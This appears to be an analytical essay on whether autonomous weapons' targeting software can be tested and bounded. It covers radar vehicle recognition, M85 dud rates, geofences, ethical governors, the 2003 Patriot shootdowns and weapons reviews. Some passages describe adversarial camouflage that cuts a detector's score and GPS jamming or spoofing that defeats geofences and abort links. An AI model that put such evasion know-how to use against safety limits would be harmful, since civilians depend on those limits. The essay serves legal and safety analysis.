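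Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how large the effect can be for radar images of vehicles. One experiment used a public collection of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scenery. Shaya trained a modern neural network on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then tested it on three cluttered ones, a factory, a city and woodland. On images from the training scenes that it had not seen before, the network named the right vehicle type 96.8% of the time. In the new scenes it managed 22.8%. (Guessing would give 2.5%.)

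One reason is that the network had learned the background along with the vehicles. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles, a network trained on the remaining scenery still named the right type in 75.6% of images from the familiar scenes, but in only 6.9% from the new ones. The same problem affects an older collection of images of ten types of military vehicle, which has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. Networks score about 99% on it, and Shaya's still scored 73.3% with the whole middle of every picture removed, including the vehicle. An engineer could not tell from the 99% alone how well a network can score without seeing the vehicle.

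Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. Networks trained on images from one downward angle scored 83 to 89% at that angle. Averaged over all of Shaya's training sets, accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Results were even worse for vehicle types that had no training images at the test angle when most other types did. At the 45-degree gap, accuracy on the missing types fell from 22.4% to 9%, mostly because the network misclassified them as types it had been trained on from that angle. An army could easily end up with a similar gap in its training data if it collects images of enemy tanks from every side but hardly any of the local farm machinery.

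None of these numbers is a false-match rate for a weapon. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a lorry, and the network had to pick one of the 40 even when none fitted well. A weapon's software could have a "none of these" option. The size of the drop is still relevant to weapons, because it could not be predicted from the results on familiar scenes, and collecting more images of sandstone and bare soil would not have revealed it.

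One possible remedy is software that detects when its surroundings no longer resemble its training data. *Distribution Shift Detection* measures both the accuracy and the delay of three such tools. The delay would matter for a munition, which may have only a few seconds between finding a match and hitting it.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Weather and scenery vary independently of the software's weaknesses, but an enemy will look for those weaknesses. A pattern that causes one error in a million randomly sampled images hardly affects the measured failure rate. But if an enemy discovers the pattern and can paint it on a vehicle, the software may fail every time it encounters one. The rule of three does not cover this case because it assumes that combat conditions come from the same mix as trial conditions.

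Even ordinary camouflage can make a detector less reliable. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles covered with branches, netting or materials that hide them from several kinds of sensor. Its performance fell substantially, although most of the photographs were close-ups in which a person could see the vehicle clearly.

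Camouflage designed to defeat detection software can cause more errors. In the 2026 study *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, researchers used image editing to add such camouflage to vehicles. They pasted two vehicles for each type of scene into five new backgrounds, with different weather and seasons, to check that the camouflage worked in more than one place. A widely used detector scored 99.5% on the clean images and 38.2% on the camouflaged ones, on a measure that combines how many vehicles the detector finds with how often it is right. The researchers edited pictures instead of painting real vehicles, so the effect in the field could be smaller.

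A munition that overlooks a camouflaged tank breaks no law, but camouflage also increases the share of strikes that result from wrong matches. In the table above, suppose camouflage cut the detection of tanks from 99% to 40% and changed nothing else. The system would then make 40 correct matches and 999 wrong ones, so fewer than 4% of matches would be tanks. A drone that keeps circling because it cannot find the hidden tanks will also scan more civilian vehicles.

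Stein and colleagues found a partial answer, which was to add AI-generated camouflage to their training pictures. The detector's score rose by about 20 points out of 100 for branches and 14 for netting, but only 4.4 for the third kind of camouflage. The method helps against camouflage that engineers have seen before. The engineers behind the drones over Zaporizhzhia would first have to find out about the plastic sheeting around its propane tanks. Tom's Hardware reports that Russia is thought to have begun AI-guided test flights of the Molniya drone only in May 2026, about two months before the July strike.

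### Shared mistakes and new versions

The rule of three also assumes that each trial adds fresh information. A thousand pictures of one lorry from slightly different angles add far less than pictures of a thousand lorries, so Shaya refused to split nearly identical images at random between training and testing. Drones that run the same software have a similar problem in use. If fifty of them fly over the same unusual excavator, they will probably either all ignore it or all attack it. Their mistakes therefore come in clusters, even if the average number is what the tests predicted.

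Engineers sometimes hope to get round the limits of testing by having two different programs check each target. If each wrongly accepts one lorry in a hundred and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly accept only one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the mistakes would be independent. In experiments, programs written by separate teams were more reliable together than alone, but by much less than independence would imply. Some inputs are inherently hard, so if one program wrongly accepts a lorry, the other is more likely than usual to accept it too.

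Strictly speaking, 3,000 clean trials support a claim only about the version of the software tested, not about later updates. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a program. They see no way to become confident in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without failure. Retraining a neural network to deal with new camouflage also changes it, possibly in ways that affect how it reacts to buses. An army at war therefore has to choose between keeping software that the enemy has learned to fool and fielding an update that has had little testing.

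A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who knows only that a development method has succeeded n times out of n should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a manufacturer whose last five weapons all met their requirements, this is six in seven. Even that is generous, because it assumes that the sixth weapon resembles the first five, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

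### The M85 bomblet in Lebanon

People can rarely compare a weapon's failure rate in tests with its failure rate in war. One exception is the M85, an Israeli bomblet about the size of a small drinks can. A single artillery shell scatters 49 of them. A bomblet that fails to explode, known as a dud, can kill someone who picks it up years later, so the M85 has a second mechanism meant to destroy it if the main fuze fails. Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1% of M85s became duds, and in the mid-2000s some of them wanted a planned treaty on cluster munitions to exempt weapons this reliable.

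When British artillery fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in southern Iraq in 2003, commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail to explode, which would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four, which would mean several thousand in total. This was one person's recollection, but tests in Norway in 2005 also found failure rates above 2% for both the British and the Norwegian stock.

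The Norwegian government then ordered a much bigger trial. In 2006 its army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 bomblets, and 104 of the bomblets failed, a rate of 1.11%. If the bomblets failed independently, the margin of error from chance was only about 0.2 percentage points.

Israel used the M85 in Lebanon in the same year. King and colleagues studied six places where the bomblets had landed and had enough evidence to calculate a failure rate at three of them. The rates were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%, roughly ten times the rate in the Norwegian trial.

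Clearance teams had reported these sites because they contained duds, so the sample excluded strikes that left none, and King and colleagues do not claim to have found an average for the whole country. They also made choices that lowered their figures, such as leaving out shells that had failed to open properly, three of which accounted for 43 duds at one site. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. At a fourth site, about 20 duds lay within a 50-by-50-metre square. At a failure rate of 1%, some 40 shells would have been needed to leave that many, and the ground showed no trace of such a bombardment.

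The trial produced a precise dud rate, but for the wrong conditions. The bomblets fell on flat, hard gravel, which suits the main fuze, so the second mechanism, which was the whole reason for choosing the M85, was needed in only 35 of 9,408 bomblets. It failed in 9 of those. A stronger propellant charge makes the bomblets spin faster, and in the trial the dud rate rose from 0.92% with the weaker charge to 1.47% with the stronger one. Israel has guns that can fire a stronger charge than Norway's could, and many of the duds in Lebanon showed damage from excessive spin or from being pushed out of the shell. Especially harsh conditions can't explain the duds, because the ground in Lebanon was mostly hard, the ammunition had been stored properly and the gun crews were professionals.

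The low figure may itself have done harm. Human Rights Watch, in a report on Iraq that King and colleagues quote, said the promise of few duds "lulled" British forces into using the weapon less carefully.

Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines and co-produced the study, has since republished it. In its *Notice of Re Release*, the organisation rejects any claim that a bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. Six sites in one country cannot show that, and the organisation campaigns against these weapons. It also points out that a 1% failure rate among all the cluster bomblets fired into southern Lebanon in 2006 would still have left about 40,000 duds there.

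The M85 bomblet does not choose targets, so its dud rate cannot be used to predict how often a drone will mistake a bus for a tank. If anything, a drone's errors are harder to bound by testing, because a mechanical fuze responds to a few physical forces while image-recognition software responds to everything in view. Bomblet failures are also easier to discover, because deminers can count the duds, whereas a drone that strikes the wrong lorry destroys much of the evidence of what its software detected.

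More realistic trials would have narrowed the gap, but they are expensive. Leon Springer, who ran the US Army's fuze office, told an ICRC meeting in 2007 that testing every condition of use would not be economical. Trials also need staff, and the Pentagon cut its operational testing office in 2025.

### A tolerated level of failure

Since no test can show that a weapon will never fail, perhaps society should decide how much failure to accept, as it already does for other dangerous products. The philosophers Simpson and Müller propose this for autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015).

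Simpson and Müller use a bridge to explain what they call the "tolerance level", the degree of reliability required. Engineers build the bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, an official inspects it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. The builder is to blame if it collapses because he put too much sand in the concrete, but possibly nobody is if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, because making it strong enough for such a flood would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. Nobody can tell from a single patient whether a medicine meets its tolerance level. If the authorities accept hallucinations in one out of a thousand patients who take a malaria drug, they have to look at everyone who takes it to see whether the rate is higher.

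A public authority would set a similar level for a weapon and license it only after thorough tests. It might, for example, allow a weapon that attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants. Manufacturers would have to meet the level, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions for which the level was set. Simpson and Müller accept that some civilians would then die without anyone being to blame.

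The obvious objection is that those civilians never agreed to the risk. Drivers benefit from the bridges they cross, and patients can refuse a drug, but civilians on the other side of a war have no say in the tolerance level and seem to gain nothing from the weapon, while it keeps the attacker's soldiers out of danger. Simpson and Müller raise this objection themselves by imagining the world of *The Wind in the Willows* with cars that only toads own, where moles and badgers bear the risk of every drive and get nothing in return.

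Simpson and Müller reply that the objection uses the wrong starting point, because civilians in a war are already at risk from human soldiers. If an army with autonomous weapons would be less likely to kill them than one without, the civilians do benefit, and they would have reason to agree if asked. Simpson and Müller compare them to villagers below a new dam, who face a small risk that it will burst but are safer than when the river flooded every few years. They therefore require that the weapon reduce the risk to civilians compared with an all-human army, and that the remaining risk be as low as technology allows.

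This is a good answer to the claim that no risk without consent is ever acceptable, which would rule out most warfare and much of ordinary life. It is less convincing as a basis for licensing an actual weapon, partly because Simpson and Müller themselves agree that it would be wrong to make a million people less safe to protect nineteen million others, even if fewer people died overall. So the risk has to fall for each group of civilians as well as on average. But a weapon that recognises vehicles by shape would spread its mistakes unevenly. It might make most residents of a town safer than artillery would and still put people who drive excavators in more danger than before. An average of one civilian per hundred combatants would not show whether that was happening.

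The second condition, that the risk be "as low as technology allows", is demanding too. If a human supervisor who can call off the strike would reduce the risk further, the condition seems to require one whenever a radio link is available. A weapon that met both conditions might then be allowed to act alone only where supervision is impossible.

Both conditions also depend on measurements. Simpson and Müller call it "a deep and difficult question" whether these weapons would be more or less dangerous to civilians than human soldiers. In 2015 they thought it feasible that software would accurately tell armoured vehicles from ordinary ones within a decade, and they suggested using it against Russian armour crossing into eastern Ukraine. They expected soldiers to learn quickly which camouflage worked, but did not think this undermined their case. Given the results for new scenery and camouflage,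 that confidence seems premature, at least for weapons used among civilian traffic. It seems more reasonable for weapons used underwater or against other aircraft, where civilians are rare, and Simpson and Müller consider these the clearest cases.

A tolerated level of error would also not replace IHL, which sets no permitted error rate. Simpson and Müller make a moral argument, and they accept that the law might do better to demand perfect reliability, because armies and manufacturers could prevent more failures if they faced liability for every one.

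Regulators can correct a mistaken tolerance level for a medicine after it goes on sale, because doctors and patients report side effects. Reports of a weapon's errors would have to come from the places it had attacked, and the government that licensed it would be at war with the people there.

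## Limits built into the weapon and human supervision

People can limit the harm done by mistakes in a munition's software, even if nobody can show that those mistakes are rare. They can confine the munition to a small area or a short flight, give it a single warhead, or keep it in contact with an operator who can call off the attack. Some of these limits work no matter how bad the software is, while others depend on sensors and signals that an enemy will try to disrupt.

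### The effect of a smaller search area

Suppose a munition searches an area of A square kilometres. Each square kilometre contains d civilian objects that resemble its target, and the software wrongly matches each of them with probability p. The expected number of false matches is then

A × d × p

With 10 square kilometres, 20 look-alikes in each and a p of 0.5%, the expected number of false matches is 10 × 20 × 0.005 = 1.0. If each match is independent of the others, the probability of no false matches among the 200 look-alikes is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. In half a square kilometre there would be only 10 look-alikes, so the expected number would be 0.05 and the chance of at least one about 5%.

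A commander can achieve this reduction by restricting the weapon to a smaller area. To achieve it over the full 10 square kilometres, engineers would have to cut the software's error rate to a twentieth. By the rule of three, they would then need about 12,000 trials without an error, instead of 600, to show that they had succeeded.

The 63% figure holds only if false matches are independent, which is doubtful because the software may mistake one type of vehicle for a target every time. In the extreme case, all 200 look-alikes are vans of the same model, and the software matches either all of them or none. The expected number of false matches is still 1.0, but there is a 0.5% chance of 200 and a 99.5% chance of none. Whether or not the matches are independent, the chance of at least one false match cannot exceed the expected number, so for the smaller area it is at most 5%, provided that p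 really is 0.5%.

That is a big assumption, because image-recognition software can perform very badly in unfamiliar scenery. If p were 5% instead, the expected number of false matches would be 0.5 in the small area, with a 40% chance of at least one, and 10 in the large area.

The calculation also assumes that the look-alikes stay in place. If traffic replaced half of them every hour, a two-hour patrol over the large area would encounter 400 look-alikes instead of 200, and the chance of at least one false match would rise to about 87%.

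### Fences and clocks

A geographic fence is software that stops the weapon from striking outside a boundary set before launch. It works only if the weapon can determine its position accurately. Most weapons get their position from satellite signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammer can drown them out, and a more sophisticated transmitter can imitate them, which is called spoofing. A spoofed drone might be over a village while its software calculates that it is in the middle of the permitted area. Weapons can also navigate using stored pictures of the terrain, which the drones at Zaporizhzhia carried. A radio jammer cannot affect these pictures, but snow, smoke or darkness might make the ground hard to recognise.

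Engineers also have to decide what the weapon does when it can't determine its position. If it holds its fire, civilians outside the geofence are safe from it, but the enemy can disable it with a cheap jammer. If it keeps operating, the geofence stops working as soon as the enemy starts jamming. An army that bought the weapon because it was hard to jam will be reluctant to have it hold its fire.

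A time limit reduces the number of passing vehicles the weapon scans and the time in which the crew's information can go out of date. It needs only a clock inside the weapon and no outside signal. A small battery that lets a drone fly for only 20 minutes also works as a crude time limit. But a time limit does not prevent mistakes in the first few minutes, and when the time runs out, the weapon has to come down somewhere, possibly with a live warhead.

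### Target lists and frozen software

A fixed list of well-chosen target classes can reduce the number of civilian objects that resemble a target. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger, with one meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. The list does not stop the software from wrongly putting a civilian object in a permitted class. The list may also include classes that are not lawful targets. The classes in the software of the Zaporizhzhia drones reportedly included petrol stations.

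Another limit is a ban on learning in the field. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Engineers can enforce a ban on learning fairly easily by storing the software in memory that the weapon cannot rewrite and checking before launch that the software is the version they tested.

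Freezing the software keeps the test results relevant, but its mistakes remain until somebody notices them and retrains it. The ban on learning in the field also does not cover changes people make between missions, so an army could still load new, untested software every night.

### A cap on strikes

A drone with one warhead can make only one strike, and three such drones can make at most three. This holds whatever the software does, even if an enemy has tampered with it. In the example of the 200 identical vans, three drones with software that matched every van would destroy only three of them. So a cap on strikes is most useful when mistakes come in clusters, which an average error rate describes badly.

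The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains a cap of this kind. According to the ICRC, a weapon can be exempt from the ban if it has fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object and to destroy and deactivate itself electronically. A shell that scatters 49 M85 bomblets exceeds the limit.

A cap on strikes does not limit the number of victims per strike, and the single drone at Zaporizhzhia killed three people. The cap also has to cover the whole operation, because a cap on each drone would still let an army that launches a thousand single-warhead drones make a thousand strikes.

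A commander with three drones, a working geofence and a timer could guarantee at most three strikes, all within a set half square kilometre and before two o'clock, even if the targeting software were terrible. That guarantee would matter a lot to everyone outside the area, but it limits only the amount of harm, and all three strikes might still hit school buses.

### Self-destruction and the rule for mines

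A self-destruct mechanism limits how long a weapon remains dangerous after its mission. The idea dates back to at least 1907, when states agreed on rules for sea mines that, according to the ICRC, require the mines to become harmless if their users lose control of them. Self-destruct mechanisms can also fail, as they did in about a quarter of the M85 bomblets that needed them in the Norwegian trial.

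*Amended Protocol II*, the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, limits how often self-destruct mechanisms may fail in anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, typically by letting a battery run flat. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If 10% of the mines failed to self-destruct, the back-up could fail in only 1% of those.

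Governments can test whether mines meet this rule. By the statistical rule of three, engineers would need about 30 mines that all destroy themselves in time to support the 10% limit, and about 3,000 that are all harmless after 120 days to support the limit of one in a thousand. An army that buys tens of thousands of mines could manage trials of this size, but they would have to resemble the conditions of use more closely than the M85's did.

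The protocol entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. It allowed states to delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. It also permits a mine to work for its first 30 days, during which it endangers farmers as much as soldiers. According to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states considered the protocol's approach insufficient for anti-personnel mines and chose a complete ban in 1997.

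Still, the rule is a useful precedent for autonomous weapons. A treaty could say, for instance, that no more than one drone in a thousand may remain armed an hour after its mission ends. It would be much harder to write a similar rule for false matches. Everyone can agree on whether a mine still works, but a false-match rate depends on which civilian vehicles are in the test and how the sensors view them. (A drone that runs out of time over a street should also deactivate itself rather than explode.)

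### A monitor that can veto a strike

Engineers can also add separate software that checks each proposed strike and blocks it if it would break a rule. The best-known design is the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the late 2000s. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that it is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

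Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It works in four steps.

1. It turns data from sensors and maps into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares these with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
3. It looks for an order that requires the attack, and blocks the attack if there is none.
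4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be too great for the importance of the target.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted zone, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

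The weapon does not fire unless every check succeeds, and the governor shows the operator which rule blocked an attack. These are merits, but the design handles proportionality much more crudely. The prototype used a table of invented values, with five levels of military importance and four levels of civilian damage. Someone would have to replace these with real values, but governments do not agree on what "excessive" requires.

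The first step poses an even bigger difficulty. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure that a robot with such a governor classifies a situation correctly, especially in wars where fighters may not wear uniforms. In the simulations, the governor received correct descriptions of soldiers, a cemetery and a taxi. Arkin's group assumed that sufficiently accurate recognition would eventually be possible. But if the camera software mistook a school bus for a troop carrier, the governor would receive the statement "troop carrier", find no prohibition that applied and approve the strike.

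A monitor with its own sensor would do better. For instance, a heat camera might show that the "tank" has a cold engine and a wooden hull. Some decoys and unusual vehicles would probably still fool both sensors.

Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the governor. He later helped adapt it for healthcare, where it monitors interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

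### What a proof can cover

Engineers can go beyond testing a monitor's rules and use formal verification, in which they try to prove mathematically that a program meets a precise requirement. One common method, model checking, checks every state the program can reach, so it covers rare sequences of events that a set of trials might miss.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied this method to a "consequence engine", a monitor that simulates each action open to a robot and discards those with the worst outcomes. Winfield's group had already tried the idea on small wheeled robots. One robot headed for a goal while others, standing in for humans, moved towards a hole. The basic scoring scheme gave 0 points to an actor who stayed safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, so the robot should bump into a human rather than let one fall in. The robot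 succeeded every time with one human in danger, but with two it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Model checking needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the scene as a simulation on a grid of five squares by five. They could prove that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the human. They did prove a narrower statement about the first human:

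□(B(danger) ∧ B(path)) → □¬B(fallen)

The square means "always", and B means that the robot believes something, meaning its software has recorded it as true. In words, if the robot believes the human is in danger and there is a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that the human has fallen in.

This statement concerns only the robot's records. In the simulation, those records were correct because the program that ran the grid supplied them. The statement would also be true of a robot whose broken camera never recorded any danger, even if humans fell into the hole.

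An engineer could prove similar things about a munition, for example that the fuse stays off whenever the navigation unit reports a position outside the fence. Such a proof is useful because it covers inputs that nobody thought to test. Fences, clocks and strike counters are good candidates because their logic is simple. But if the enemy spoofs the satellite signal, the munition could satisfy the proven rule and still strike a village. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that formal verification can provide "some evidence", but accepts that a fully formal proof is probably unrealistic for a complete, complex system and that programs that learn are likely to be especially difficult to verify.

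More recent work has extended both the monitors and the proofs. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) models risk-based ethical decisions with Petri nets, which describe mathematically how a system moves between states. *Formal Raising* (2026) applies ethical verification throughout a system's development and cites Ghosh and Smith's method, which allows for changing surroundings and several agents, with a drone as the test case. Other designs combine learned risk assessment with explicit rules. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that governors judge single actions or short plans, and proposes tracking how far a system's behaviour has deviated in total. For a weapon, that might catch a series of borderline strikes that would each pass alone.

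The most ambitious proposal, from Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) in *Law at the Speed of AI*, is to write legal authority, including a military mission plan, in a form that software can check each time an AI agent acts. The paper lists empirical validation among the open questions. A weapon with such a system would still need an accurate description of the scene, because even a word-for-word copy of the law in its software would not help if it misclassified a bus as a tank.

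### The abort link

A human supervisor can use information that the target profile leaves out, such as a crowd walking into the street or a radio message that the battle is over. Some weapons strike only after a person approves the target, so they are not autonomous in the sense used here. Others strike unless a person intervenes. The difference matters most when the communications link fails, because a weapon that doesn't need approval can still strike when the supervisor can no longer stop it.

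Jamming is a main reason armies want autonomous weapons, so an abort link is likely to be unavailable on the missions for which they bought the weapon. Engineers could make the weapon abort automatically when it loses contact, but then, as with the fence, the enemy could defeat it with a jammer.

Even with a good link, a supervisor may have little time to intervene. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that begins its dive 300 metres from the target will hit it in about 11 seconds. A supervisor watching one drone might manage to look, judge and press the button in that time, but one watching twenty probably could not.

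In the search over 10 square kilometres, the expected number of false matches was 1.0. If the link works for 60% of them and the supervisor stops 90% of those, supervision prevents 54% of the false matches and the expected number falls to 0.46. If the supervisor tends to trust the software and stops only half, it is 0.7. The smaller search area reduced the expected number to 0.05 without any link.

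The ICRC wants users to be able to deactivate autonomous weapons wherever feasible. Where deactivation is not feasible, it wants the weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves. An army with two suitable autonomous weapons may have a legal duty to pick the one it can switch off quickly. But the ICRC does not accept that a technical feature, such as a self-deactivation mechanism, is enough by itself to fulfil the duty to take precautions.

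### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In 2003 the Patriot, a highly automated weapon that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft even though American crews were supervising it from its control stations. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how, on 22 March, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a crew shot down a British Tornado jet after mistaking it for an Iraqi missile designed to attack air defences. In a second incident, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The two incidents killed Kevin Main and David Williams, the Tornado's crew, and Nathan White, the Navy pilot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

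*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the supervision. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. The system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and other possible sources of error.

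After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked the target again. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare for a possible engagement. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile where the false track had been and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

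The officer in the loop could have prevented the shot, but that officer's order released it. The safeguard depended on someone remembering, under pressure, how two settings interacted. Hawley says the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

Investigators disagreed about how much to blame on automation. According to the Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command attributed the loss of the Tornado to a fault in the aircraft's device for identifying itself as friendly, and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, agreed that identification had worked very badly, as it had in many earlier exercises, but also criticised the largely automatic operation and crews "trained to trust the system's software". *Machine Failing* (2024) blames a disconnect between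 the Army's users and the software contractors during development. These explanations are compatible, and together they suggest the crew was a weak last check on failures that had started elsewhere.

The crews also had to pick out a few enemy missiles among many friendly flights. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, and estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million such observations, two shootdowns would mean one fatal mistake per million. But because there were so few real targets, two of the system's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

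After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. But Hawley says the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war, since there is often no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is approaching.

### Why people supervise machines badly

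The Army later asked Hawley's laboratory to find out what had gone wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air-defence centre, described the supervisor's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Vane worried about crews' lack of vigilance and their "unwarranted trust in automation".

Hawley argues that automation makes supervisors worse at the task it leaves them. They have little to do, so their attention drifts. They practise less, so they are slower to see what is wrong and to take over. Long periods without trouble also make them complacent. They need more training than operators of older systems because they have to understand how the software works as well as the battle, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley warned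 about many of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, and an investigator told him after the war that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

The Army has since taught crews to question what the system tells them. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script. American air and missile defence systems had also operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. He says people claimed to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

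Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that insists on checking each one will be overwhelmed, so trusting the system too little can also be fatal. Close human involvement can fail as well. *Machine Failing* also examines the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its captain gave the order to fire.

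We cannot infer from one crew's disaster how common such overconfidence is. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output automation bias, and the tendency to distrust it even when it is right algorithm aversion. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both in an identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants had help from either a human or an AI decision aid, which the researchers described as either more competent or less competent.

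People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the description of the aid also affected the results. The participants were members of the public rather than soldiers, and a survey task cannot reproduce the conditions in a Patriot control station at night. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) has since compared automation bias and algorithm aversion at the US Military Academy with those in the general public.

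Armies cannot rely on training alone to solve the problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots. If the pattern Horowitz and Kahn found also holds for soldiers, a short introduction to a weapon's AI could make them worse at supervising the weapon, because they would know enough to stop distrusting the software but too little to recognise when it is wrong.

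## How states review and approve weapons before use

Geographic limits, caps on strikes and human supervisors protect people only if someone with authority requires them before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I gives states that responsibility. It requires any party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

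The duty binds more than 170 states, including Russia, China, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. It applies to buyers as well as makers, so a government that imports a drone cannot simply rely on the exporter's review. The United States and Israel never joined the Protocol, but the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed.

### From specification to verdict

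Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy a munition that searches for armoured vehicles. A legal review would typically go through these steps.

1. The reviewers establish what the munition is for: which targets, in what surroundings, and with what instructions to the crew.
2. They check whether a treaty bans this type of weapon. If a device explodes when it detects a person, for instance, they have to ask whether it is an anti-personnel mine.
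3. They apply the general prohibitions, on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are indiscriminate, or that do severe and lasting damage to the environment.
4. They ask whether a crew could respect distinction, proportionality and precautions while leaving the choice of target to the software.
5. They approve the munition, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

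Reviewers can mostly skip the fourth step for a rifle because the soldier who fires it will judge each target, but part of that judgement is already in an autonomous weapon's software when they review it.

A lawyer can often tell from the specification whether a treaty bans a weapon. To answer the fourth question, the lawyer also needs to know the target profile, the rate of false matches in each type of environment, and what the munition does when it loses its position or its radio link. Tests can put only rough limits on some of these. If the manufacturer offers nothing more than "99% accuracy", an honest reviewer would have to ask for more evidence.

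### When new software needs a new review

Article 36 does not define how much a weapon must change to count as new. The ICRC advises states to review any modification that alters a weapon's function or effects. This advice is easy to apply to a missile with a bigger warhead, but harder to apply to a drone that may get retrained software every week.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires a new approval for a previously approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. This approval process is separate from the legal review.

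Under this rule, repairing the radio would need no new approval. Adding buses to the target profile almost certainly would, as would moving the munition from the desert to a city, even if the code stayed the same. An enemy could also make an approval obsolete by inventing a new kind of decoy. The hardest case is retraining the software to see through camouflage, because the software may make different mistakes even though its list of targets hasn't changed.

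Whether an updated weapon goes through review depends largely on who decides if the update is substantial. Under the directive, the armed service that owns the weapon submits it for approval. If the service asks, a working group of officials advises on whether approval is necessary, but a service that is sure its update is minor may never ask.

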